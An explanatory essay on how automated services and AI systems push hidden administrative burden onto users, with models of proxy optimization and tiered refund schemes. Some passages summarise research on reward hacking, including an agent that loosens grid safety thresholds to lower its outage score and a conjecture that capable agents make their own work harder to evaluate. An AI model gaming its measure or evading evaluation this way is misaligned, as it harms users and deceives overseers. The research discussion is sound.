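# How optimizing systems shift costs onto people as hidden administrative burden

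## What administrative burden is and how a service can move it onto its users

Administrative burden is public administration scholars' term for the time and trouble people face in dealing with an organization's procedures, such as finding out the rules, filling in forms and waiting for an answer. They developed the idea to study government, especially welfare benefits and public health insurance in the United States, and research under that name dates from about 2012. It also matters for services run by software or AI, because these can look faster and cheaper in their own figures while their users do more of the work.

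An invented case shows how a service can move this burden onto its users. Nadia receives a monthly housing benefit. In March an automated check compares her file with payroll data, treats a one-off bonus as a regular wage, and stops the payment. The letter she gets mentions a change in her circumstances and gives a web address. She spends two hours working out what the change could be. The web page opens a chatbot, which takes her reference number, displays the income rules and links to an upload page. She sends two payslips. Nine days later a text message tells her that documents are missing. She opens the chat again and has to explain the bonus again, because the chatbot keeps no record of the first conversation. This time she learns that she needs a letter from her employer. Getting it takes four unpaid hours at the payroll office. She uploads everything again, including the payslips.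 Finding and scanning the papers has now taken her three hours. In a third chat she asks when she will hear, and is told that her case is under review. She borrows the rent from her sister. The payment starts again seven weeks after it stopped, with arrears but no explanation.

The provider's dashboard shows those seven weeks as three four-minute chats, none of which reached an employee, so Nadia appears to have received quick service. By her own count, she spent a little over nine hours on the problem, lost half a day's pay, ended up owing her sister and lived with uncertainty for seven weeks.

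### The three costs, and uncertainty

Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, set out the framework that most later work uses. They started from an existing definition, a person's experience of policy implementation as onerous, and divided that experience into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from searching for information about a service and working out whether and how it applies to you. Compliance costs come from following the rules, which includes completing the application, supplying documents and responding to officials' further requests. Psychological costs include the stigma of using an unpopular program, the loss of autonomy, and the stress of the process itself. Herd and Moynihan kept this division in their 2018 book, *Administrative Burden: Policymaking by Other Means*. *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* summarizes their compliance costs as time,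 effort and money.

The evidence for learning, compliance and psychological costs is uneven. On learning costs, Moynihan and colleagues cite surveys of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax benefit for low-paid workers, in which 43 percent did not know it existed and 33 percent wrongly believed they did not qualify. Even highly educated people can face these costs. Selker (2026), in *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*, reports that Moynihan recalled not knowing how to complete his own US immigration forms despite having a doctorate in public administration. The evidence is strongest for compliance costs. Help with the application raised food-stamp applications by almost 80 percent compared with people who had only learned that they were eligible. Both groups knew about the benefit, so ignorance can't explain the gap. The evidence is thinner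 for psychological costs. A mailing meant to reduce the stigma of the tax credit did not raise claims, and researchers had run few experiments on the degrading treatment most likely to put people off. Moynihan and colleagues also warn that studies often can't separate the costs, so some of the apparent benefit of reducing paperwork may come from reducing humiliation.

Researchers have often failed to distinguish a rule from the experience of complying with it. Bækgaard and Tankink (2022), in *Administrative Burden*, complained that "burden" sometimes means what the state does and sometimes what people go through. Halling and Bækgaard (2023), in *Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Interactions*, reviewed 119 articles and working papers and built a model that separates state actions from the three costs as people experience them. State actions include both the law and the way staff apply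 and communicate it. They wanted more experiments on whether and how these actions produce the costs.

The same form is harder for some people than for others. *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* describes how poverty, illness and age-related cognitive decline make people more likely to need help from the state and also reduce the mental resources they need to get it. An organization therefore can't measure the burden on its users by counting the fields on its forms. The experience can also get worse without any change in the rules, for instance because the helpline closed.

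Uncertainty is not one of the three named costs, though it may be the first thing Nadia would complain about. Moynihan and colleagues mention it under psychological costs, saying that people who depend on the state for income, health care or immigration status are likely to suffer more stress if they don't know whether they will get it. This seems too narrow, because people also work to get rid of uncertainty. Madsen and Hjelholt, in *Digitalisering og administrative byrder* (2024), report a classification of 10,106 calls to Denmark's parental-leave office. A quarter were about the status of a case, and these callers typically wanted to know whether the office had their papers and when it would decide.

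Uncertainty also makes the same wait more burdensome. If Nadia had known in March that the money would return in seven weeks, she could have asked her sister for a loan of a known size and length. User cost, meaning everything a service requires of the person it serves, therefore has to include uncertainty as well as time, effort and money.

### When the provider is a firm

Moynihan and his co-authors confined the concept to dealings with the state, and Moynihan has continued to exclude private providers. They drew the line there because they set out to explain effects that mostly don't arise when, for example, a customer seeks a refund from a phone company. In their account, burdens affect whether people get what the law entitles them to. People also learn from burdens where they stand with the state, which can influence whether they vote or take part in politics at all, and elected officials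 can use burdens to make policy without a public debate.

The description of the costs does carry over to settings outside government. *Characterizing and Addressing the Financial, Time, and Administrative Burdens of Cancer* applies all three to patients' dealings with health insurance: deciphering coverage, obtaining prior authorization, disputing bills, and the anxiety that goes with these tasks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's related term, "sludge", was never limited to government. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) defines it as "excessive or unjustified frictions" that consumers, employees, students and others meet. Unlike "administrative burden", the word implies a negative judgment. As Moynihan told the journalist Kalena Thomhave, "red tape" tends to refer to the rules themselves, and "burden" to how people experience them.

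The main difference between a firm and a public agency is that the firm's customers can sometimes leave. A bank that makes it tedious to open an account will lose applicants to other banks, so competition puts some limit on hassle before a sale, whereas someone who needs income support has no other agency to try. This limit is weaker once the firm has the customer's money. A traveller who gives up on a refund can choose another airline next time, but the first airline keeps the fare. *Sludge and transaction costs* gives inconvenient refund conditions and subscription traps as examples, and notes that firms can profit at consumers' expense. A firm may be better off when a customer drops a refund claim, whereas a benefit policy fails by its own official standard when an eligible person gives up on claiming.

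### How the costs move

A provider can increase the burden on users without changing what they are entitled to. It can require self-service, make users wait, demand proof repeatedly, leave users to correct its errors, and remove the human contact, all of which Nadia experienced.

Self-service transfers the clerk's work to the user. Since 2015, Danes have had to apply online for most public benefits unless they obtain an exemption. Madsen and Hjelholt, who used to work for the institution that administers the two benefits they studied, describe savings as the main aim of Danish digitalization. The savings were to come first from faster internal work and then from transferring tasks to citizens and companies. Their data on calls to the parental-leave office show which tasks citizens took on. Only 2 percent of callers wanted technical help. A third were planning their leave, and many of these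 had read the rules but could not tell how the rules applied to their case. Some callers were finding out what their employer had to do so that they could pass on the instructions. The title of an earlier study of compulsory self-service, *The accidental caseworker*, fits this role. The call data leave out people who managed alone, so they show what kinds of trouble people had but not how common it was. In Norway, *Administrative burden in digital self-service* found that online applications for financial assistance created new burdens for vulnerable people, who then turned to front-line staff for help.

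For the other routes, the most detailed material comes from Israel. Holler and Tarshish, in *Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Encounters* (2022), interviewed 20 people who had claimed disability or income support from the National Insurance Institute. One woman described queues of up to two and a half hours that could end with a clerk telling her that pages were missing. Another waited about ten months for approval, and each contact during that time seemed to bring a request for another document. Staff also lost papers that claimants had handed in. A disability claimant received too little in some months, or nothing, because the institute had wrongly recorded her as earning 20,000 shekels a month, and she had to go to the office in person to correct this.

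Some users also can't reach a human being. One man described a loop in which the call centre promised a reply within 48 hours, the reply settled nothing, and another 48-hour wait began. Another was so pleased to get a caseworker's direct number that he saved it in his phone with four exclamation marks.

The routes make each other worse. A claimant named Heli waited two years for back payments because one document was missing and nobody had told her. She found out only because a friend's sister-in-law worked at the institute and could look up the file. The error was small, and most of the harm came from her having no ordinary way to ask about her claim.

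Holler and Tarshish recruited partly through Facebook groups and advocacy organizations, and everyone they interviewed eventually got the benefit. Their study can't establish how often these things happen, and it leaves out people who gave up, who may have had a worse experience. It also includes some contrary evidence. Several claimants welcomed online forms, and Heli much preferred waiting at home to losing a whole day on a trip to the office.

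### What the dashboard counts

A proxy measure is a number people use to steer a system because it stands in for what they want from it. One example is the average waiting time that agencies publish for their phone lines. Another is the containment rate, which is common in services where people reach a chatbot or phone menu first. It is the share of contacts that end in an automated channel without reaching a human, whether or not the problem was solved.

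Nadia's three chats give a containment rate of 100 percent, the same as one chat that fixed everything. The rate can even rise because the service got worse. Suppose 100 people contact a provider, the chatbot solves the problem for 50, and the other 50 go straight through to staff. Containment is 50 percent. Now suppose the provider hides the link to a human, and each of those 50 has two fruitless chats before reaching staff on the third attempt. Of the 200 contacts, 150 now end with the chatbot, so containment rises to 75 percent, even though the chatbot solves no more problems and staff still handle the same 50 people.

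Real figures are harder to interpret. After the Danish call study, the parental-leave office added a planning tool, a page where parents could follow their case, and a phone menu that played callers a message about their online options. Incoming calls fell by 12 percent and answered calls by 18 percent, about 40,000 fewer a year. More callers hung up after the message and did not call back. Madsen and Hjelholt take this as a sign that learning costs had fallen. They may well be right, since website visitors also moved toward the self-service and case-status pages, and the status page addressed the question behind a quarter of the calls. But the two percentages imply that the share of incoming calls that were answered fell by about 7 percent, and phone records don't show whether callers who hung up had found what they needed or given up.

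Proxy measures can also lead a provider to invent new demands. Moynihan and colleagues retell the case of a company that ran a job-training program for welfare recipients and was missing its job-placement targets. The company decided that some participants lacked motivation and required 40 hours of classes, with no absences, before anyone could receive benefits.

The remedy for a one-sided measure is a second column. For Nadia's case the account looks like this:

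| Provider cost | User cost |
|---|---|
| One automated check, with no clerk's time | Two hours working out what the letter meant |
| Three automated chats, with no employee on the line | Twelve minutes of chat, and the same story told again |
| Storage for two sets of files and a brief review at the end | Three hours finding and scanning papers, and four unpaid hours getting a letter |
| Almost nothing while the case sits in the queue | Seven weeks without the benefit, a loan for the rent, and no date |

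Cost shifting shrinks the left column, or makes the provider's measure look better, by adding to the right column. Most dashboards show only some version of the left column.

### Chosen, accidental and avoidable burden

The table doesn't show whether anyone intended these burdens. The check that misread Nadia's bonus could be a mistake, and so could a chatbot without a memory. Moynihan and colleagues argue that burden is often a deliberate political choice, and that it appeals to politicians because the length of a form looks too dull to fight over. They studied Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes or disabilities, under three governors of Wisconsin. Tommy Thompson's administration told staff to look for missing proof themselves before refusing anyone. Jim Doyle's administration once enrolled people automatically, using data the state already had. Scott Walker's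 changes included a renewal fee and a longer exclusion for people who missed a premium, but also automatic renewal for some groups. Moynihan and colleagues infer intent from the match between each governor's stated aims and the changes that followed. That is reasonable evidence about governors, but a weaker guide to software, where a burden can come from a default setting that nobody discussed.

Some burden is also worth having. Moynihan and colleagues say that burdens often serve legitimate purposes; a check on income takes effort from applicants but keeps money for those who qualify. Some economists go further and defend hassle itself as a way of sorting applicants by need. The two-column account is compatible with all of this, provided someone looks at what the burden demands of people.

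Automation can reduce work for both the provider and the user, most clearly when the provider reuses data that it or another agency already holds. For Denmark's supplementary pension, ATP Livslang Pension, a resident gets a letter shortly before pension age announcing the payment. Unless she postpones it, the money arrives in her account without her applying or sending any documents. In the United States, *Most Americans support minimizing administrative burdens for Medicaid recipients* lists automatic renewals and pre-filled forms among the ways to shift work back to the state. At the British government's AI Studio, Webb, in *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, uses the three costs as prompts for designing AI agents, asking for example how an agent might tell people about a service they don't know exists. These are still design questions, and there are no results yet.

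The Danish pension depends on simple, objective criteria, good public registers, and a law that lets the agency use them. Many services lack these conditions. Even in Denmark's system, pensioners abroad benefit less, because they often have work histories that the registers don't cover, must use self-service pages designed for residents, and have to prove every year that they are still alive. A manager told Madsen and Hjelholt that the office spends 35 seconds on a case inside Denmark and 35 minutes on a case abroad, and that the number of pensioners abroad keeps growing.

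## Models of a system whose objective leaves out users' costs

Nadia's two columns can be modelled with simple arithmetic. Suppose a benefits office has ten units of resources, counting staff time, computing and money. Let x be the speed the office reports, and y the user time it spares, for instance by checking a file properly before stopping a payment. Each unit of resources produces one unit of either x or y, so x + y = 10. Let the true value of the service be ln x + ln y. The logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a small increase in either good adds more value when there is little of it. We also assume y can't fall below 0.1, because even a very bad service spares its users some time.

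An even split is best and gives a true value of about 3.22. But the office tracks only speed, so it has its software maximize ln x. Here is the path if the office starts out slow and considerate:

| Reported speed x | User time spared y | Proxy, ln x | True value, ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.95 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

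The proxy is a good guide to true value up to the even split. Beyond that point, the proxy rises from 1.61 to 2.29 while true value falls to about zero. Most of that fall occurs between x = 9 and x = 9.9, a step that adds less than 0.1 to the proxy and lowers true value for the users by 2.2.

### The general result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that this pattern is common. Its model describes the world by L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each one. A constraint function also rises with every attribute and determines which combinations are feasible, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person can act only through a machine, whose proxy objective includes only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L. The machine improves the proxy step by step, staying within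 what is feasible, until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are hard to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting point. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also eventually leads to a loss of utility.

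The paper's first theorem says that if the machine settles in some state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose user time were still above its bound. The machine could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy, and then use those resources to increase speed, which would raise the proxy. So the machine would not yet have reached the proxy's maximum. This is why y ends at 0.1 in the example rather than at a tolerable value such as 3.

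Reaching the lower bound need not be disastrous if conditions there are still tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions to prove that the loss can be unlimited. The first is that, for any level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set, roughly one that includes its own edge and doesn't run on forever in any direction. Pushing the world far enough in any direction therefore makes it either infeasible or bad, which excludes cases where ever more speed keeps making up for ever less user time. The second is that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Given compactness, for any level of utility there is a bound at which optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below it. They also prove a converse, that where compactness fails, a machine can maximize some incomplete proxy without this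 guaranteed loss.

The proof fixes a level of utility, say 1. By compactness, one of the feasible states with utility of at least 1 has the highest proxy score. If the lower bound leaves room, shifting a little from an attribute the proxy omits to one it includes produces a feasible state with a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least 1. A system that keeps raising its proxy score must therefore pass the highest score available at that level, and every feasible state with a higher score has utility below 1. The same argument works for any other level.

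In the benefits office, lowering the floor under y lowers the final true value, from −0.01 with a floor of 0.1 to −2.30 with 0.01 and −4.61 with 0.001. The theorem's bound would fall toward minus infinity, but the floor here has to approach zero because of the logarithm. Diminishing returns make the compactness condition plausible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources put into it, and show that, under some regularity assumptions, the condition holds if every sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. At the end of the office's path, a unit of resources would do about a hundred times more good if put into users' time than if put into speed.

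### Floors, starting points and weights

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out a gap in the theorem that matters for services, because the lower bound on a neglected good can leave people better off. In one of his examples, utility is the sum of two goods and starts at 4. Although compactness holds, maximizing one good alone raises utility to about 4.25, because the neglected good reaches its lower bound before much harm is done. He also finds compactness too demanding, since it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, and a proxy can do harm even where there is a limit to how bad things get.

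Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This condition is easier to apply to a service than compactness, because one can ask whether users would accept the fastest service imaginable if it came with as much hassle as the provider could impose.

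Maximizing speed alone can still improve a service that was bad enough to begin with. Suppose an office is so disorganized that it gets good use out of only 1.5 of its ten units, with x = 1 and y = 0.5. Maximizing speed alone raises its true value from −0.69 to −0.01, even though the value for users' time falls to its minimum. Someone who now waits a year for a muddled decision may well prefer a quick and unhelpful website. The model is therefore not a general argument against automation, because the result depends on how good the service was before.

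An objective can include users' costs and still lead a system to neglect them if it gives them the wrong weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, an agent runs a restaurant's kitchen with accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both still reach their maximum where satisfaction is completely sacrificed to the number of meals. In general, such a proxy can lead to the worst state on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where one attribute can rise only if another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that these proxies exist but say they haven't shown them to be likely.

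In the benefits office example, if the objective becomes ln x plus one hundredth of ln y, the software still lowers y to 0.1, the same level as when the objective leaves users out. If the weight on ln y is one tenth, y settles at 0.91 and true value at 2.11, which recovers about two thirds of the loss.

### Holding users' costs constant, or changing the target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. The first lets the objective refer to the full state of the world. In their model, the machine must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and its proxy is the person's true utility with those values held fixed, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. The provider can therefore remove waste but can't take from users. Suppose the office starts at x = 3 and y = 5, with two units going to waste. The software can raise speed to 5, which raises true utility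 from 2.71 to 3.22. If the office starts at the even split, nothing is wasted and the software can't raise speed any further.

In practice, a provider that doesn't measure how much time its users spend can't easily promise to leave that time unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that avoiding effects on a large, unknown set of attributes will probably remain hard.

The other remedy is regular updating, in which a person checks the state of the world at fixed intervals and either issues a new proxy or switches the machine off. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing, because in the worst case the machine wrecks an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which reduces unmentioned attributes only as far as doing so improves the proxy. Real organizations can violate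 this assumption, as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did when a phone target created idle time.

With an efficient machine, the person should build the proxy from the attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive, so that small improvements in the proxy improve utility. At x = 2 and y = 8, a unit of resources does four times as much good in speed as in user time, so speed is the right target. At the even split, the two do equal good, and the shifting should stop. If the software shifts seven units between reviews, the office's true value falls from 2.77 to 2.20, and users are worse off than when it started. The guarantee therefore holds only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

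Combining both remedies works even better. If the proxy always includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds everything else constant, the process converges to the best feasible state. Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests optimizing until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. That requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, though even this can be hard to see when effects arrive late or other causes intervene. For example, a benefits office might receive appeals months after the software change that provoked them, during a recession that raised appeals anyway.

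### Why weaker rewards can be better

Three decades earlier, economists had studied a version of this problem in how employers pay workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer whose worker divides effort among several tasks. Some tasks produce results that can be measured, though with noise, and others produce no measurable result. The employer can pay a commission only on what it can measure. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) groups this model with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's as models of rewards based on imperfect proxies. The important difference is that Holmstrom and Milgrom include the worker's own cost of effort. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

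Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Tests capture basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking. For one measured task (1) and one unmeasured task (2), the best commission on the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort curves, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort the worker withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit of effort on the measured one. The numerator is therefore the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the other. The denominator grows with the noise in the measure, σ², and the worker's dislike of risk, r. When the tasks are substitutes, the best commission is smaller, and it falls to zero or below if the lost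 effort is valuable enough. When they are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly.

The case for paying no commission is clearest in home renovation. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worthless. If the contractor cares only about the total amount of work, not how it is divided among tasks, even a small bonus for punctuality leads them to put all their effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to work up to a point without extra pay, so under a fixed price the contractor still does some work and is happy to divide it as the client prefers. The fixed price is therefore better, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This would explain why bonuses for timely completion are rare in home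 renovation and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

The same reasoning applies to a call centre paid by the number of cases it closes. Explaining to a caller why the payment stopped takes time that staff could spend closing another case. A smaller bonus per case would help, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure. The centre could keep speed targets for staff who reset passwords and drop them for staff who handle disputed claims, so nobody has to choose between the two kinds of work.

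Some evidence on how firms pay and organize workers fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force instead of using independent representatives. They also note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentives. This evidence does not measure what customers went through.

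A fixed wage works because people bring some effort and standards of their own, which software that maximizes ln x does not. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the multitask model to AI agents and add a number, λ, for the degree to which evaluation drives an agent's behaviour. The rest, 1 − λ, reflects the true aims as far as the agent has absorbed them. Only this second part leads the agent to work on unmeasured qualities, so they conclude that it puts too little into them whenever λ is above zero.

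The size of the shortfall in y varies greatly with λ. In the benefits office, with equal weights on speed and user time and an evaluation that covers only speed, a λ of 0.5 leads to x = 6.7 and y = 3.3, for a true value of 3.10, just below the maximum. True value falls to 2.11 at a λ of 0.9 and to about zero at 1. Even a modest concern for users, if genuine, prevents most of the damage.

### What holds back real services

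None of these papers fits its model to data from a working service, so the only way to test the models is to check their assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine's only connection to people's utility is through the proxy. Professional norms break this assumption because they lead people to do parts of the job that nobody measures. For example, a clerk may phone a claimant about a missing page when closing the file would look better in the statistics. If an office replaces the clerk with software, it loses that habit unless someone builds it in.

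The assumption of a fixed proxy fails when a provider learns from complaints about costs it wasn't tracking and changes its targets. But complaints give an incomplete picture, because complaining takes time, which adds to user cost, and people can complain only about problems they can see. The Israeli claimant who waited two years for back payments, for example, didn't know that a document was missing. If managers have a target for the number of complaints, that number becomes another proxy, which they can improve by making the complaint form harder to find.

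Competition raises the model's low bound on user time, y. If customers leave as soon as y drops below 2, a firm that maximizes speed stops at x = 8, and true value is 2.77 instead of zero. This happens only where people can leave, so y still falls to near 0.1 for a benefit claimant or a traveller owed a refund. A legal cap on user cost would also limit how far y can fall.

Some changes help both the office and its users, so there is no trade-off between them. Denmark's automatic pension payment saves the office work and the pensioner an application. Such gains are possible when an office has been wasting resources or when new technology lets it do more. Working faster can also go together with saving users' time, since a correct first decision spares both the office and the user a second contact. Wang and Huang note that effort spent on measured qualities can also improve related unmeasured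 ones, but they expect some neglect to remain as long as the relation is imperfect.

More resources don't protect users by themselves. Suppose automation raises the office's budget from 10 to 14. An even split would now have a true value of 3.89, up from 3.22 with the smaller budget. But if the software still maximizes speed alone, it puts nearly the whole budget into speed (x = 13.9, y = 0.1), and the true value is only 0.33.

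### What stronger optimizers would change

When an incomplete objective stays fixed, better software gets closer to the harmful extreme. The last row of the office's table is the most worrying because the final gain in the proxy is so small. A manager adjusting staffing by hand might never find that gain, or might not think it worth pursuing, but a strong optimizer will find it. A pilot with weaker software could therefore show a reasonable balance between speed and user time, and the same objective could do serious harm after an upgrade.

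Experiments with language models show a similar curve. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimized a model against a learned proxy for human judgement. The proxy score kept rising, while the score used as ground truth peaked and then fell. The ground-truth score came from another fixed model rather than from people, so the experiment is better evidence about optimization than about users. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same sequence in training. A high proxy reward goes with real quality early on, but superficial features later dominate the score.

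*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a fixed objective that judges an agent only by outcomes. It proves that, under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that knows nothing, unless the designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. In one example, an agent maintains software for an electricity grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. The paper also proves a result named Goldilocks' Law, under which some proxy containing very little information can still improve on the starting point if the designers limit how hard the agent optimizes it. In the benefits office, this corresponds to moving from x = 2 to x = 5 and stopping.

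The catastrophe result probably has little relevance to benefits offices. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, or related only within separate groups, whereas in a service a slightly longer wait is usually only slightly worse. Goldilocks' Law applies more easily because it matches the rise and fall in the office's figures.

Wang and Huang argue that the number of ways an agent's tools can interact grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, so a provider whose spending on evaluation grows more slowly will check a shrinking share of what can go wrong. For example, an agent that can read files, send letters and stop payments might do each task correctly but stop a payment before the letter arrives. Wang and Huang predict that the same model, given more tools, will get worse on the qualities nobody evaluates, and a provider could test this. They also conjecture,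 without a full proof, that beyond some level of capability an agent will put effort into making its own work harder to evaluate, so more capability could make results worse.

A single overall score seems able to help, although Wang and Huang expect it won't because one number carries too little information. The expression ln x + ln y is a single number, and software that maximizes it reaches the even split. With that objective, stronger optimization helps users because it gets them to 3.22 sooner and finds savings that a weaker system would miss.

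Neth stresses that the theorems describe where optimization ends in the long run, and that without further assumptions about the path, a provider can't use them to tell whether its own service is still improving or has already passed its peak.

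## Models in which hassle saves the provider money or screens applicants

The benefits office that maximized speed wasted its users' time because its objective left that time out, but it gained nothing from their hassle. Economists have also modelled providers that do gain from hassle. A firm pays fewer refunds if claiming one is tedious, and a benefit program may reach needier people if those who need it least decide that applying isn't worth the trouble. Both effects depend on some people giving up, so it matters a great deal who gives up.

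### Why the first agent can't give you a refund

*Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a firm that handles complaints at two levels. A dissatisfied customer first reaches an agent who may pay only up to a limit. She can accept the agent's offer or escalate the claim to a manager who can pay more. Escalating takes more calls, waiting and explaining, so she does it only if the extra money is worth the trouble. People with small losses tend to stop at the first level, while those with large losses carry on. The firm takes this into account when it sets the agent's limit, and the paper's main result is that the firm can make more profit with two levels than with one.

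Their article for general readers, *Why is customer service so bad?*, draws on interviews with call-centre managers and a study of more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. One call centre in India served a seller of language-learning products. Its first-level agents could send a replacement or look up an order, but the firm forbade them to give refunds. A caller who insisted on a refund had to phone the headquarters in the United States during business hours.

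A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the profit comes from. Suppose 100 customers have valid claims, with losses spread evenly between $0 and $100. A firm that refunds everyone in full pays $5,000. Now it lets first-level agents refund up to $20 and sends anyone who wants more to a manager, who pays in full. If reaching the manager takes $30 worth of time and annoyance, a customer who lost $40 would spend $30 to gain another $20, so she settles for the first $20. A customer who lost $70 escalates. The dividing line is a loss of $50, and it moves with the hassle:

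| Hassle of reaching a manager | Customers who escalate | Refunds the firm avoids | Effort spent by those who escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 70 | $50 | $700 |
| $30 | 50 | $450 | $1,500 |
| $60 | 20 | $1,800 | $1,200 |

Doubling the hassle from $30 to $60 quadruples the firm's saving, because more people settle and each gives up more on average. The saving from a $10 hassle might not cover the expense of running a second level. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), an early version of the model, similarly finds that the tiers are profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough.

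At $30, customers lose $1,950 in missing refunds and wasted effort so that the firm can save $450. At $60, they lose $3,000, but only 20 escalate their complaints. A manager who judged service by the number of escalated complaints would conclude that it had improved.

The tiers also stop some false claims. Someone whose laptop works might talk a phone agent into a refund, but won't want to carry it to a shop for inspection. Dukes and Zhu count this as a second advantage of the structure, and argue that saving on refunds can explain why the structure is so common. The interviews confirm that firms restrict their first-level agents, but are weaker evidence about motive, since a firm worried only about fraud might set the same limits.

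### Who gives up, and when firms hold back

Hassle costs differ between customers. Suppose two people have each lost $70, and reaching a manager costs one of them $30 and the other $60, perhaps because she can't make calls at work. The first escalates and gets $70. The second would net only $10 by escalating, so she accepts $20 instead. The firm has paid them different amounts for the same loss without deciding to.

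Dukes and Zhu's article refers to surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs with customer service. The model implies that a firm selling mainly to such customers will pay them less on average. In a summary from the University of Minnesota, Zhu says that a firm whose customers are unlikely to escalate can also restrict its first-level agents further, raise prices and lower quality. The higher prices and lower quality would also affect customers who never complain. Dukes and Zhu deduced these effects from their model and did not compare what firms actually paid to different groups.

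Zhu expects firms that rely on long-term customers to use fewer tiers and give more redress, but probably to charge more for the product. Firms with few competitors have less reason to worry about annoying their customers. In a survey cited in the article, complaining customers were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and telephone companies, as the model would predict. This pattern is only suggestive, because a lot can go wrong in these businesses, which could also explain the frustration.

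Competition can even make service worse when a market has only a few firms. If one firm moves all its telephone service to chatbots to save on labour, the others have a reason to do the same, and an annoyed customer who switches will reach another chatbot (Financial History, 2024, drawing on an interview with Dukes).

### When the first level costs almost nothing

Human agents limit how much hassle a firm can profitably impose, because the firm pays them for every conversation. If a first call costs $6 in wages, 100 complaints cost $600. A $30 hassle avoids only $450 in refunds, so the first level is profitable only if it also saves managers enough time. An AI agent at ten cents a contact would handle all 100 complaints for $10, so even a $5 hassle, which avoids just $12.50 in refunds, would be profitable. The firm could also make the conversation longer at almost no extra cost.

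Customers could gain from cheap agents too. Suppose the firm lets the AI refund up to $70 instead of $20. If reaching a manager still takes $30 worth of effort, nobody has a reason to escalate, since no loss exceeds $100. The firm avoids the same $450 in refunds, because losses are spread evenly, and customers no longer spend $1,500 worth of effort reaching managers. But an AI that can't check losses will pay fraudulent claims of up to $70, so this arrangement works only if it can look up the order, inspect a photograph or run a diagnostic test.

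*Customer Service Operations* models each service channel as a gatekeeper that either keeps helping a customer or transfers her to a more skilled and often more expensive provider. One of the firm's choices is how far to train an AI chatbot. If customers whose problems the chatbot can't solve tend to give up and cost the firm nothing further, the firm has less reason to pay for more training. The hassle cost in the model is an assumed number, so experiments with chatbot-first service are needed to find out how many customers actually give up.

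### The best case for hassle

Saving a firm money is a poor justification for hassle when customers lose more than the firm gains. Screening applicants for public benefits is a better one. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, asked how a government should help people when it can't observe their need. A generous payment to everyone who appears poor tempts better-off people to appear poor. Making the payment less attractive to better-off people can leave more money for people in need.

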